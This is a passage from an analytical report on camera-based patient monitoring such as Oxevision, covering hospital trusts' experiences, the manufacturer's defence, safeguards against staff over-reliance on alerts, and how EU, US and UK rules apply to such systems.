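Oxford Health drew a more favourable conclusion, although its early experience was mixed. It installed Oxevision in six rooms on a men's ward in 2017. In its report on the pilot, the trust described a "need for greater transparency and openness from the supplier". It had to suspend testing twice, once stopping all use until the company gave assurances about governance and security. It still added seven wards in 2022 and more between 2024 and 2025. Unlike North East London, it has required patients in bedrooms to opt in from the beginning.

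South London and Maudsley stopped using Oxevision for practical reasons. It had used the system in one seclusion room, which closed, and in a single-patient unit, where the patient's placement ended. It identified no problems with the system in either place, which is mildly reassuring, but with two such small installations this could easily be due to chance.

### The manufacturer's case

Laura Cozens, the company's head of patient safety, told Channel 4 News that Oxevision was never designed to replace nurses or meaningful engagement with patients. She said technology cannot take the place of a conversation, a clinical assessment or a therapeutic relationship, but it can give staff more information about a patient's wellbeing and alert them to situations that may need attention. The procedures at North East London, Oxford Health and East London all likewise stated that the system did not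 replace staff's existing observations or judgement.

Cozens also says the company supports explicit consent. But when Channel 4 News asked whether the company checked that hospitals obtained consent, she replied that it only manufactures the technology: "We don't tell organisations how they should use this." She believes the organisations and their clinicians are best placed to decide how to use it. She told the inquiry in October 2025 that the system may not suit everyone.

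This division of responsibility is partly reasonable. A company outside the hospital cannot know whether a nurse has visited a particular bedroom, and clinicians should decide how often a patient needs a check. But the manufacturer designs the mute function and the screen and supplies many hospitals, so it is better placed than any one trust to notice that staff keep muting alerts. If it learns of a common and dangerous form of misuse, a reminder not to use the product that way may not be enough.

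The company's most concrete evidence is a count of 1,774 incidents. LBC quotes Cozens as saying that in each one the system helped staff respond when a patient might otherwise have come to serious harm. She also said that it had played a crucial role in preventing serious incidents, including falls on a dementia ward, and that it freed staff from paperwork. Some of those responses may well have saved lives, because with ordinary checks every 15 to 60 minutes, help for a patient who has stopped breathing could come far too late.

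The number is still hard to interpret. LBC does not report the period covered, the number of patients, or who judged that serious harm was likely. Staff would have found some of the incidents anyway at their next check. The count also includes only successes. Estimating the benefit would require the company to publish the missed incidents and false alerts from the same wards, and to show how much sooner staff arrived because of the system.

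When Cozens returned to the inquiry in October 2026, she said, according to UA.News, that the available evidence should not be read as proof that Oxevision is ineffective, unsafe or without benefit. She is correct, since the inquiry's statisticians found limited support for the system rather than evidence that it fails. But her point is a weak defence of putting cameras in thousands of bedrooms, especially those of patients who do not want them.

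### Essex's move to opt-in use

The Essex trust changed its policy after a patient's complaint. In March 2026 the ombudsman for NHS complaints told the trust to revise its policy and to compensate the patient, known as Miss B, for failings in how it had used Oxevision in her treatment. According to Stop Oxevision, the trust then carried out a rapid review, which offered a choice between pausing the system and continuing with immediate controls. The trust kept using the system, but the cameras are now off unless a patient gives informed consent. It has also commissioned a wider review.

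A 2025 review had already given only "limited assurance" about how the Essex trust obtained consent. This suggests that the written policy alone could not show whether patients had really agreed, and that the new one will not either unless somebody checks the records and talks to patients.

Opt-in use should reduce the distress of patients who do not want a camera. It does not address the failures in Elise Sebastian's case, because staff can still mute a consenting patient's monitor and miss her checks. It may also create a new risk, because on a ward where some cameras are on and others are off, a nurse might assume that the system is monitoring a patient who has refused it. The ward would have to make each camera's status obvious and base each patient's observations on their needs, whether or not the camera was on.

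### The Information Commissioner's investigation

Bindmans, acting for Stop Oxevision, asked the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, to investigate whether the system collects, processes and keeps patients' data lawfully. UA.News reports that the commissioner opened an investigation earlier in 2026, but gives no outcome.

Recording is one of the disputed points. NSUN says the company conceded for the first time on 13 October 2025 that Oxevision records. A campaigner from Stop Oxevision told Channel 4 News that it records 24 hours a day. East London's evidence confirms that the trust can request recordings to review an incident. The recordings intrude on patients' privacy, but they could also help establish how a patient died and when staff last entered the room.

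The commissioner is examining data protection, not whether the system prevents deaths. A finding on whether the data processing was lawful would not show whether the wards are safe or whether the cameras had contributed to a death.

### Has the inquiry's chair made interim recommendations?

Baroness Lampard, who chairs the inquiry, had apparently issued no interim recommendations by 21 October 2026, when Stop Oxevision's *Whose job is it anyway?* (2026) was still calling for them after the October hearings. The campaign's lawyers, lawyers for other bereaved families and the charity INQUEST want her to recommend removing Oxevision in Essex and across the country. In their original, narrower request in December 2025, they asked the Essex trust to safely stop using the system in all ward bedrooms within three months and keep it off until the inquiry finished its work.

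Lampard has said she would make early recommendations if she identified issues that "might pose an urgent risk to patient safety" (Patient Safety Learning, *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks*, 2026). She could do so without proof that a camera caused a death, but she also has to consider the risk of switching the system off. If cameras have only added to observations, wards should be able to stop using them without extra staff, though they would lose some early alerts. If wards have relied on cameras in place of observations, removing them without providing more nurses could leave patients with even fewer checks. This is presumably why the December request was for a safe halt over three months rather than an immediate one.

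Any recommendation would not be legally binding, as Ireton explains in a briefing for the inquiry. Nicholas Griffin, the inquiry's lead lawyer, told the Lampard Inquiry (2025) that its role was not to act as a regulator or to intervene in the care of current patients. It would therefore be up to NHS England, the regulators or the trusts to act on the chair's recommendations.

Stop Oxevision argues that these bodies have repeatedly passed responsibility to one another, and that NHS England had known of concerns for more than five and a half years. The campaign also says evidence at the October hearings showed that its work had influenced NHS England's 2023 letter to trusts. Later, after the campaign had reviewed how trusts used the system, NHS England followed up with trusts and referred ten of them to the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services.

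## What reduces over-reliance on the system?

No study appears to show that any safeguard stops ward staff from relying too much on vision-based monitoring. The most direct evidence comes from a trial in which doctors diagnosing written cases did better when a traffic light indicated how far to trust the AI's advice. Hospitals have tested some changes to bed alarms, and Ocuvera has run its cameras in silent mode, but those studies measured falls and accuracy, not whether nurses kept checking their patients. The case for most other safeguards rests on evidence from medical imaging or on reasoning about how errors happen.

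### A traffic light beside the AI's advice

A behavioural nudge changes how people see a choice but leaves them free to decide. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial led from Lahore, randomised 72 physicians already trained to use AI. They assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and a traffic-light confidence rating for each recommendation.

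The light's colour depended on confidence ratings for the recommendation from three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1). Under the trial's registered plan, the light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green if all three ratings were 100%.

Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the nudged group's diagnostic reasoning 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial's abstract does not report separate effects for correct and wrong advice. If the whole gain came from the three cases with wrong advice, scores on those cases would have risen by about 15 points. But a green light may also have persuaded doubtful physicians to accept correct advice, so part of the gain may have come from greater reliance on the AI. The researchers planned to compare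 the effect across the three colours, which should help to separate these explanations.

The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial cannot show whether the accuracy figure helped beyond the traffic light. The planted errors may also have been easier for the rating models to catch than the mistakes ChatGPT makes in normal use. GPT-5.1 might make the same mistakes and rate them highly, and a green light beside wrong advice could make automation bias worse. The trial did not test ward monitoring.

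A traffic-light signal showing the software's confidence beside a camera's breathing rate would take staff only a second or two to read, though they would need longer if it prompted them to count the breaths again. But the software's confidence would have to be reliable, and LookDeep's confidence in a patient's position differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 45 points. The colours could also confuse nurses, because LookDeep's and Oxevision's screens already use green, yellow and red to show a patient's risk or alert status. A nurse might think green means the software is sure the patient is safe. Adding an explanation is not enough either, since explanations barely reduced the harm from biased AI in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues.

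### Judging before seeing the output

A clinician who makes her own judgement first can compare it with the software's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's diagnosis before giving their own, while others gave theirs first and could then revise it.

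Whether physicians consulted the AI before or after making their own judgment made no clear difference to their overall scores. They averaged 85% when they consulted it first and 82% when they consulted it second, compared with 75% without AI, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. Those who consulted the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Judging first took 57 seconds longer per case, but the difference was not statistically significant.

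These results are weak evidence against the safeguard. Automation bias matters when the AI is wrong, but the researchers planted no errors. The AI alone averaged 87%, so physicians who relied on it would usually have gained. Physicians' scores for the diagnosis and next steps still dropped in 8% of cases after they saw the AI's opinion, so judging first does not fully protect people when the AI is wrong.

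The AI also copied the physicians' diagnoses. In a sample of cases, it listed all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it was given them first, and 3% of the time when it was not. A hospital that wants two independent judgements therefore has to keep the physician's answer from the AI as well as the AI's answer from the physician.

A nurse could count a patient's breaths for a minute before looking at the camera's figure. Doing this for 30 patients three times a day would take 90 minutes, much of the time the camera was meant to save. Checking one reading in ten would take nine minutes a day and still show whether the nurse's count and the camera's usually agree. Nobody appears to have tested this on a ward.

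### Training and warnings

A general warning that AI makes mistakes does not help staff tell right output from wrong, because it appears beside both. They also see it so often that they will probably stop reading it. Courses have another problem, which is that staff take them away from the moment of use. A nurse may understand automation bias in a classroom and still skip a quiet room at four in the morning because three call bells are ringing. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians who had taken a 20-hour course still did much worse when given wrong advice. A course may therefore satisfy a legal duty to train staff without changing much on the ward.

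A hospital trial of alarm reduction also suggests that information alone has limited effect. Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, randomised 18 Melbourne wards to use fewer bed and chair alarms or none. The wards had information sessions, a local champion and reminders, and some also required a manager's permission for each alarm or removed alarms from the storeroom. Even so, wards assigned to use no alarms did so in only 29 of 45 monthly measurements. Some exceptions were legitimate, because staff could use an alarm when they judged it essential.

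Training on a system's known errors should help more because staff learn where to look. A ward could show nurses clips of events its own cameras missed, such as a slow slide from the bed or a fall behind a curtain, and list the rooms without cameras. For 40 nurses, a ten-minute session would take about seven hours of staff time, compared with 800 hours for a 20-hour course. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot that combines a lecture on AI's limits with a practical exercise for medical students. Neither error-specific training nor this exercise appears to have been trialled in ward monitoring.

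### Fewer and better alerts

Fewer alerts should reduce alarm fatigue and leave nurses more time to check on patients. The trial by Pu and colleagues is the closest test on wards, though it used pressure sensors instead of cameras. The researchers also reduced the number of patients with alarms, not the types of alert. Over 157,037 patient-days, the estimated fall rate was 0.22 per 1,000 patient-days higher with reduced alarm use than with usual use (95% CI 1.89 lower to 2.34 higher).

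The researchers concluded that reducing alarms was acceptable because a one-sided test narrowly ruled out an increase of 2 falls per 1,000 patient-days. Clinicians and managers had chosen this limit as the smallest benefit that would justify using alarms. The limit is generous, because 2 more falls would be a 40% to 67% increase on the usual hospital rate of 3 to 5 per 1,000 patient-days. The result for wards that tried to eliminate alarms was too uncertain to show that this was safe, although patients there reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less. A ward with cameras could turn off the types of alert that rarely lead to action, but that needs its own test.

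*Enhancing Patient Safety Through an Integrated Internet of Things Patient Care System* evaluated a mattress sensor that can alert staff when a patient sits up, moves to the edge of the bed, or leaves it. Staff choose whether to receive the early alerts for each patient, based on the patient's risk of falling and whether family can help. The study found fewer falls with the system, but it was not randomised and cannot show whether letting staff choose contributed.

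Individual thresholds also make sense for vital signs. *Veritas-RPM* (2026), a paper on remote monitoring, lists differences between patients, movement and poor signals among the causes of alerts that need no action. With a shared threshold, a healthy patient with a slow pulse could set off alerts all night. Nurses would need a minute or so to choose each patient's settings, and should review them every shift, because a sedated patient may be awake and restless a few hours later.

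A strict threshold can also miss real falls. *TaFall* (2026) reports a 27-day test of thermal sensors in four rooms at two care facilities, in which the software classified a fall only if it put the probability above 95%. The false-alarm rate was 0.00126%. If the software made one judgement a second, that would still be about one false alarm per room per day. The rate does not show how many real falls the threshold would miss.

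**A short clip.** A nurse can dismiss many false alerts by watching a few seconds of video. On the illustrative ward, watching a 15-second clip for each of the 43 daily false alerts would take 11 minutes, compared with about an hour if each visit took a minute and a half. But the median time between leaving the bed and falling was 18 seconds in LookDeep's data, so the nurse should start walking to the patient while the clip plays. Lee and colleagues tested a camera system with a video check on a ward and found no clear reduction in falls, but they could not separate the effect of the check from that of the alerts.

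The software can also check with the patient. Junca and Junca built a prototype that speaks to a person who may have fallen, and it can also call a contact. They tested the conversation only with someone playing the resident, and a confused patient might say she was fine while lying on the floor.

The muted monitor in Elise Sebastian's case is the clearest argument for a mute that lasts only a few minutes, appears on every screen, and records who used it and why. A nurse washing a patient could silence the alerts without having to remember to turn them back on. Using it would take a few seconds each time, and staff may cover or unplug the camera if muting becomes too much trouble. No ward trial of such a mute appears to exist.

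### Showing when the camera cannot see

A monitoring system is silent either because nothing is happening or because it cannot see the patient. A nurse who cannot tell which will probably be reassured in both cases. This matters most for omission errors, because the nurse has no output to question.

Suppose a system detects 95% of dangerous events when its view is clear, but its view is blocked 20% of the time. If events are equally likely at all times, it misses 24% of them, and five-sixths of those misses happen while the view is blocked. Perfect detection when the view is clear would still leave 20% of events missed. A sign that the view is blocked could help with most of the misses by prompting a nurse to check on the patient.

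The sign has to show more than whether the camera is on. In Junca and Junca, the bedroom camera worked for 98.2 of 98.4 hours, but it did not capture the fall in 15 of the 24 clips that covered the moment of one. The researchers staged these falls, so the proportion may not be typical, but a light that showed only that the camera was on would have been misleading in all 15 clips.

PACS-AI, a platform that hospitals use to run AI on medical images, gives a reason whenever a model does not run. Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026) report in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* that 92 of 607 jobs at the Montreal Heart Institute failed because the files lacked the type of image the model needed. Without a stated reason, a doctor might have taken the missing result as a sign that nothing was wrong. TRACER, by contrast, counts "unable to identify" as "no".

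On a 30-bed ward where the cameras had no view 20% of the time, six patients would be out of view at any moment, on average. Sounding an alert for each one would add to alarm fatigue, so a silent symbol on the main screen and the nurses' phones would be better. Staff would still need time to clear the view or check those patients in person. No study appears to have tested this on wards, so the benefit there is an inference.

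### Silent mode and logged feedback

A hospital can run the software in silent mode to learn how often it is wrong on the hospital's own patients before any nurse starts to trust it. Ocuvera did this on hospital wards. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a study in England, used its silent-mode results to choose settings and prepare the system's safety documents.

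On the illustrative ward, four weeks in silent mode would be long enough to measure false alerts and bed exits, but not missed falls, because only about one fall would occur. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that silent testing cannot directly show changes in staff workload. It also cannot show over-reliance, because staff have no output to rely on. But it gives the hospital time to count nurses' unprompted checks before the alerts go live, as a baseline for later comparison.

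Few hospitals seem to use silent mode this fully. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covered 75 studies. Most reported technical measures, but far fewer checked the output against what was clinically true at the time, and relatively few discussed how people would use the system. The review found no formal guidelines for such trials.

The PACS-AI platform combines silent testing with feedback after launch. Six Canadian hospitals have installed it. Four mainly use it to analyse past images, while the heart institutes in Montreal and Ottawa use it during care. Each model has to run silently before clinicians see its output, and it needs a label that lists its intended patients and known ways of failing. The platform then records each result, the model version and what the clinician did with the result.

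Over 13 weeks in Montreal, clinicians rated 14.9% of the reports, and 78.1% of their 638 ratings were positive. The most common complaint, in 41 of the 140 negative ratings, was that the AI had missed a clinically relevant finding. Kadoury and colleagues warn that the positive share does not measure accuracy, because clinicians look more often at flagged cases and cases where they disagree with the AI. Kadoury and colleagues built and run the platform, and their article reports no patient outcomes.

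A ward could ask nurses to press a button after each alert to record whether the patient needed help. At five seconds each, 43 alerts a day would take less than four minutes. However, this would work less well than it does for medical images, where a doctor can look at the image and notice a finding the system missed. Nurses would rate only the alerts they received, so their ratings would not show when the system had failed to send one.

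### Checks that do not depend on alerts

The simplest protection against omission errors is to schedule nursing observations by the patient's condition, whether or not the camera is on. In the hypothetical ward used earlier, independent checks reduced missed events from 10% to 3%. But the camera then saves no time on rounds, which weakens the financial case for buying it.

No trial appears to have compared fixed rounds with rounds that nurses adjust to the camera's output. The Melbourne trial suggests that alarms affect what else staff do. On wards with fewer alarms, patients were more often visible from outside the room. But on wards that tried to eliminate alarms, patients less often had a call bell within reach, so removing alarms does not automatically improve other care.

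Drills that simulate missed falls can make up for the rarity of real ones. An organiser could put a mannequin on the floor of an empty monitored room, turn off that room's alert, and time how long staff take to find the mannequin. The organiser should never withhold a real patient's alerts. A drill might take two people less than an hour. Some drills should happen on busy shifts, when staff are most likely to skip rounds.

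The hospital must also log each drill. Junca and Junca initially counted some tests of their system's response as ordinary living, and discovered the mistake only when they reviewed the prototype's records. Their tests examined the software, and nobody appears to have run such drills to measure over-reliance on ward cameras.

**Audits of periods without alerts.** Reviewing a random sample of video can reveal missed bed exits, as it did for Ocuvera, but the sample will rarely contain a fall. The illustrative ward produces about 18,500 patient-hours of video for every fall, so a reviewer who watched 100 random hours would have about a 1 in 185 chance of seeing one. A more efficient approach is to review periods without alerts in which something probably happened, such as when a patient was in bed in one image and in a chair in the next. Incident reports and call bells can help identify other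 such periods. Because these periods are not typical, they cannot give an overall miss rate, but they can supply real examples for training.

**Tests after updates.** According to Gervasi and colleagues, the Bergamo system's data are used to improve its algorithms continuously, so nurses there may have learned the faults of a version that has since been replaced. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire AI models in routine practice.

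PACS-AI supplies ten reference examinations with each model, and a hospital has to reproduce the expected results before using the model. Its developers added this check after different versions of the underlying software processed the same images differently. Ten cases can reveal a faulty installation but not a moderate loss of accuracy. If an update to a fall detector reduced its sensitivity from 95% to 85%, it would still detect all ten falls in a ten-clip test about one time in five. A ward would need to test each update on a larger set of its own clips, then run it briefly in silent mode. Building that set would take hours of staff time, but rerunning the test after each update would take very little.

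## What do law and official guidance require?

A camera that measures a patient's breathing for clinical use is a medical device in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom. A camera that only sends fall alerts may not be, so one product can have a function that an outside body has assessed and another that only the manufacturer has checked. Of the three, only the European Union appears to have a binding AI rule that mentions automation bias, and it does not apply to medical devices until August 2028. American and British bodies have published mostly advice on how staff should use these systems.

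### When is a monitoring system high-risk in the European Union?

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026.

Article 6(1) of the Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. The Medical Device Regulation is one of those laws. According to Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), the regulation requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, for all devices except class I devices that are neither sterile nor used for measuring. Software that monitors breathing is in class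 IIa or higher, so it needs a notified body and is high-risk.

Fall alerts are harder to classify. The regulation's definition of a medical device covers products for preventing disease and for diagnosing, monitoring or treating injury, but does not mention preventing injury. A company that sells a camera purely to prevent falls can therefore argue that the camera is not a medical device. If so, and if no other law on the list requires an outside assessment, Article 6(1) does not apply, even if a missed fall could be dangerous. A wireless connection does not change this, because under the Omnibus an assessment needed only for radio interference does not count.

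However, the high-risk rules would probably cover the fall alerts if the company built them into the device that measures breathing. The Omnibus defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) lists detecting situations that may lead to physical harm as an example of a safety function, and counts missed events, false alerts and late output as possible failures. Fall alerts fit this description well, but the draft's examples are mostly machines, such as a vision system that stops a robot when a person comes near. The draft is also not binding, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version.

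Under the draft, the manufacturer's intended purpose includes what it claims in its sales materials. A company that advertises that its system reduces falls would therefore struggle to describe the alerts as just a convenience for staff.

Annex III of the Act also lists uses that are high-risk whether or not the product is a medical device. Osborne Clarke highlights one of the Commission's examples, a system that captures patients' gait and sorts them into early and advanced stages of disease. By the same reasoning, a camera that used movement to sort patients by whether they had delirium could be high-risk. A camera that only counts breaths or reports a fall does not obviously sort people in this way. Having a clinician review the output does not take a system out of the high-risk category.

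### When do the EU rules start?

The Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices that use AI. It also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly, but did not move medical devices. Osborne Clarke notes that separate proposals for medical technology may still change how the Act and the medical device rules fit together.

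If a camera system is in use before 2 August 2028, such as one a hospital installs in 2027, the high-risk rules for medical devices will cover it only if its design changes significantly after that date. It is unclear how large a software update would have to be to count as a significant change. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, and this may apply to systems in many public hospitals.

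For every AI system, including a fall detector that is not high-risk, manufacturers and hospitals must already take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who use it. The original Act required them to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but since the Omnibus they no longer have to guarantee any particular level. A short course would probably satisfy the current requirement.

### What must manufacturers and hospitals do under the AI Act?

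Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The manufacturer can build these safeguards into the product or specify them for the hospital to carry out.

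Article 14's wording is better suited to commission errors, where staff act on a wrong output, than to omission errors, where they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. A nurse can override a wrong breathing rate, but if the camera misses a fall, there is no output to override. The duty to make malfunctions noticeable could help if manufacturers understood it to include showing when the camera cannot see the patient. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure whether nurses check patients less often once the cameras are on.

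Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers, which here means hospitals and care providers. A hospital that uses a high-risk system must:

- follow the manufacturer's instructions;
- give responsibility for oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system, and if it may present a risk to health or safety, suspend its use and inform the manufacturer and the authorities;
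- report a serious incident immediately, first to the manufacturer and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities;
- keep the system's automatic logs, if it controls them, for at least six months;
- tell affected workers and their representatives before it uses the system in their workplace.

A nurse with 30 patients at night may have the training and authority to question the camera's output but no time to check the rooms herself. A regulator could decide that she lacks the "support" the article requires. However, the article sets no staffing level and leaves hospitals free to organise their own resources.

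Osborne Clarke warns that an organisation may also take on the manufacturer's duties if it changes an AI tool's purpose, for example if a hospital uses a fall camera to screen for delirium. The Omnibus then requires the original manufacturer to tell the organisation about the system's known limitations and ways of failing, unless the manufacturer had clearly specified that nobody should turn the product into a high-risk system.

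The Omnibus does not amend Articles 14 or 26, but it lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where other product laws already give equal protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. This power covers Article 14 and the rules on how systems generate logs, but not Article 26. The Commission could therefore reduce manufacturers' duties for medical devices before those duties apply, but not hospitals' duties under Article 26.

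### When does the FDA treat camera software as a medical device?

In the United States, the legal requirements depend mainly on what the manufacturer intends the software to do. Measuring pulse or breathing from video is a medical device function. The FDA created a category for Oxehealth's software and placed it in class II, the middle of three risk classes. A new product of this kind normally needs FDA clearance, which requires the company to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

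The nearest category for fall alerts is the bed-patient monitor, which FDA regulations define as a battery-powered device under a mattress that signals when a patient tries to leave the bed. These monitors are in class I, the lowest class, and companies can usually sell them without FDA review. A camera serves the same purpose but does not fit the definition. The exemption from review also excludes products that use a fundamentally different technology, so an AI camera might need clearance. A fall-alert product is therefore probably a medical device, but it is less clear whether the FDA must review it before sale.

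A manufacturer might try to avoid device rules altogether by calling its alerts decision support. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The guidance does not bind companies, but the underlying law does. Software must meet four conditions to qualify:

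1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory diagnostic devices, or patterns or signals from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and does not have to rely primarily on them.

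Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that the FDA revised this guidance on 6 January. The change matters little for software that fails the first condition. In Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Bill Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, says that any product that analyses images directly still counts as a device. He was discussing radiology, and a picture of someone sitting on the edge of a bed is less obviously a medical image than an X-ray. But software that estimates breathing rate from video would almost certainly fail the first condition.

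Urgency is another obstacle for fall alerts. According to Mondaq, the FDA removed most of the language that automatically excluded software for time-critical decisions under the third condition, and made urgency a factor under the fourth. The FDA cites automation bias, since a professional with too little time to consider other information is more likely to rely on the software. The National Law Review notes that the old exclusion remains in at least one place, perhaps by oversight. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* argues that urgent software is still a device, because the FDA's own examples treat it as one.

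Under either reading, a fall alert is unlikely to qualify for the exclusion. A patient can fall within seconds of leaving the bed, so a nurse has to act on the alert before reviewing the basis for it if she is to arrive in time.

The FDA also does not actively regulate some low-risk wellness products. AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* reports that the FDA's 2026 guidance clarifies when products that sense the body non-invasively can qualify. A sleep sensor sold to healthy people might qualify, but a sensor sold to hospitals for watching patients who may deteriorate would not.

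### What do the Joint Commission and the states add?

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on the responsible use of AI. It advises hospitals to set up a governance structure for AI, assess risks and bias, monitor tools after installation, train staff and report AI safety events confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital does not lose its accreditation simply for ignoring it.

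State legislators have been more active. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counted more than 280 state bills on AI and health in the first half of the year, of which 29 had become law in 20 states.

California's Assembly Bill 2575, which did not become law, would have declared that workers who provide direct patient care are free to use their professional judgement, and prohibited employers from retaliating against them for doing so. National Nurses United, a union that supported the bill, described this as a right to override unsafe AI output without fear. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill would also have prevented a company or hospital from arguing in court that it was not liable because a worker had failed to override the AI. An amended version on LegiScan's *CA AB2575* would have required employers to tell staff every year that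 they could request information about the decision-support systems they used.

Associations of doctors, hospitals and health plans opposed the bill. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026), which appears to describe the same bill but does not give its number, reports an objection that the bill's definition of AI could cover tools already regulated and in wide use. The Legislature passed the bill, but CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026) records that the governor vetoed it on 30 September. Californian nurses did not get the new protection, although their existing professional duties still apply.

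In Washington, a law in force since June 2026 reserves nursing titles for licensed humans, according to The Washington Nurse (2026). This stops a company from calling its software a nurse but does not appear to affect what happens when a nurse disagrees with the software. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4804* (2026) comes closer to addressing such disagreements because it would put AI decision support under a registered nurse's control. It would also make violations of its AI provisions grounds for disciplining nurses, so it could add to their duties as well as their authority. The bill was in committee in February.

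### Who regulates the cameras in the United Kingdom?

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices and can restrict or stop the supply of unsafe ones. British law defines a medical device much as EU law does, and leaves the same uncertainty about whether software that gives fall alerts counts as one. Normally, software that monitors breathing needs a certificate from an independent approved body.

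The Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects health and care services in England. Its guide *Digital contactless patient monitoring technologies in mental health in-patient services* states that the MHRA, not the CQC, regulates the medical devices inside these systems. CQC inspectors examine how wards use the systems. They look for trained staff who understand proper and improper use, an individual care plan or risk assessment for each patient, and evidence that patients still get the care they need in person. The guide also says hospitals should not use the systems to cut staff. The guide is not law, but the CQC can enforce the regulations behind it, which cover consent, safe care, staffing and governance.

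NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* (2025) sets out eight principles. Hospitals should seek consent from every patient who has the capacity to give it, and should never apply a technology to a whole ward as a blanket measure. They should not use technology to make up for low staffing or to reduce the time staff spend with patients. If there is little good evidence for a product, they should test it and have it independently evaluated before installing it widely. They should include temporary staff in training and have a plan for withdrawing the technology.

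The principles are guidance, even where they use the word "must". NSUN called them vague and disappointing because they urge trusts to use technology legally and ethically without obliging them to do so. That is a fair description of the document's legal force, but several of the principles restate duties that already bind trusts under human rights, data protection and mental capacity law. According to NHS England, if a trust's use of these technologies is unlawful, the most likely reason is a breach of human rights or data protection law.

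The principles leave trusts considerable discretion, as one trust's attempt to apply them shows. The North Staffordshire Combined Healthcare NHS Trust's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2025) includes a review of two wards that were piloting Oxevision. Of 66 patients admitted over four months, 24 consented, one refused, 40 lacked the capacity to decide, and one was unknown. Staff therefore had to make a best-interests decision for most patients, but they recorded these decisions in clinical notes that were hard to search, so the trust could not easily check how well staff had justified using the camera.

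The review also lists as a benefit that staff on the intensive care ward no longer had to enter bedrooms to record 15-minute checks. Patients may well sleep better for it. But NHS England warns against technology that reduces staff time with patients, and the trust did not measure whether staff used the time they saved to talk to patients later. The review refers to a "significant body of peer-reviewed literature" on the product's benefits, but does not discuss the systematic review that NHS England quotes in the principles, which found that the evidence does not support using surveillance technology to improve safety on these wards.

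The published guidance partly supports Stop Oxevision's complaint that the official bodies pass responsibility to one another. The MHRA covers the device, the CQC covers the care, the Information Commissioner covers the data, and NHS England gives advice. The CQC also tells its inspectors to check how wards use the systems, so at least one regulator accepts some responsibility for that. But none of these roles fully covers automation bias. If an accurate camera leads nurses to make fewer checks, the device has no fault for the MHRA to find, and the CQC will notice only if its inspectors compare the checks staff made with those they should have made.

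Both the CQC guide and NHS England's principles apply only to mental health wards. A general hospital that installs cameras to prevent falls must follow the ordinary rules on safe care and data protection, but has no equivalent guidance on this technology.

### How would the rules apply to one product?

Suppose a company sells a ceiling camera that sends fall alerts and measures breathing. A hospital installs it on an ordinary ward.

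| | European Union | United States | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing measurement | Medical device now. High-risk AI from 2 August 2028 | Medical device that normally needs FDA clearance | Medical device that normally needs an approved body's certificate |
| Fall alerts | Unclear if sold alone. Probably high-risk as part of this product | Probably a medical device, but may not need FDA review | Unclear if sold alone |
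| Staff training | Measures to support AI literacy now. Trained people in charge of oversight from 2028 | Joint Commission advises it | General duty to train staff. Specific guidance only on mental health wards |
| Logs | Automatic event logs from 2028, kept for at least six months | Hospital files on reportable incidents | Accurate patient records, but no specific rule on alert logs |
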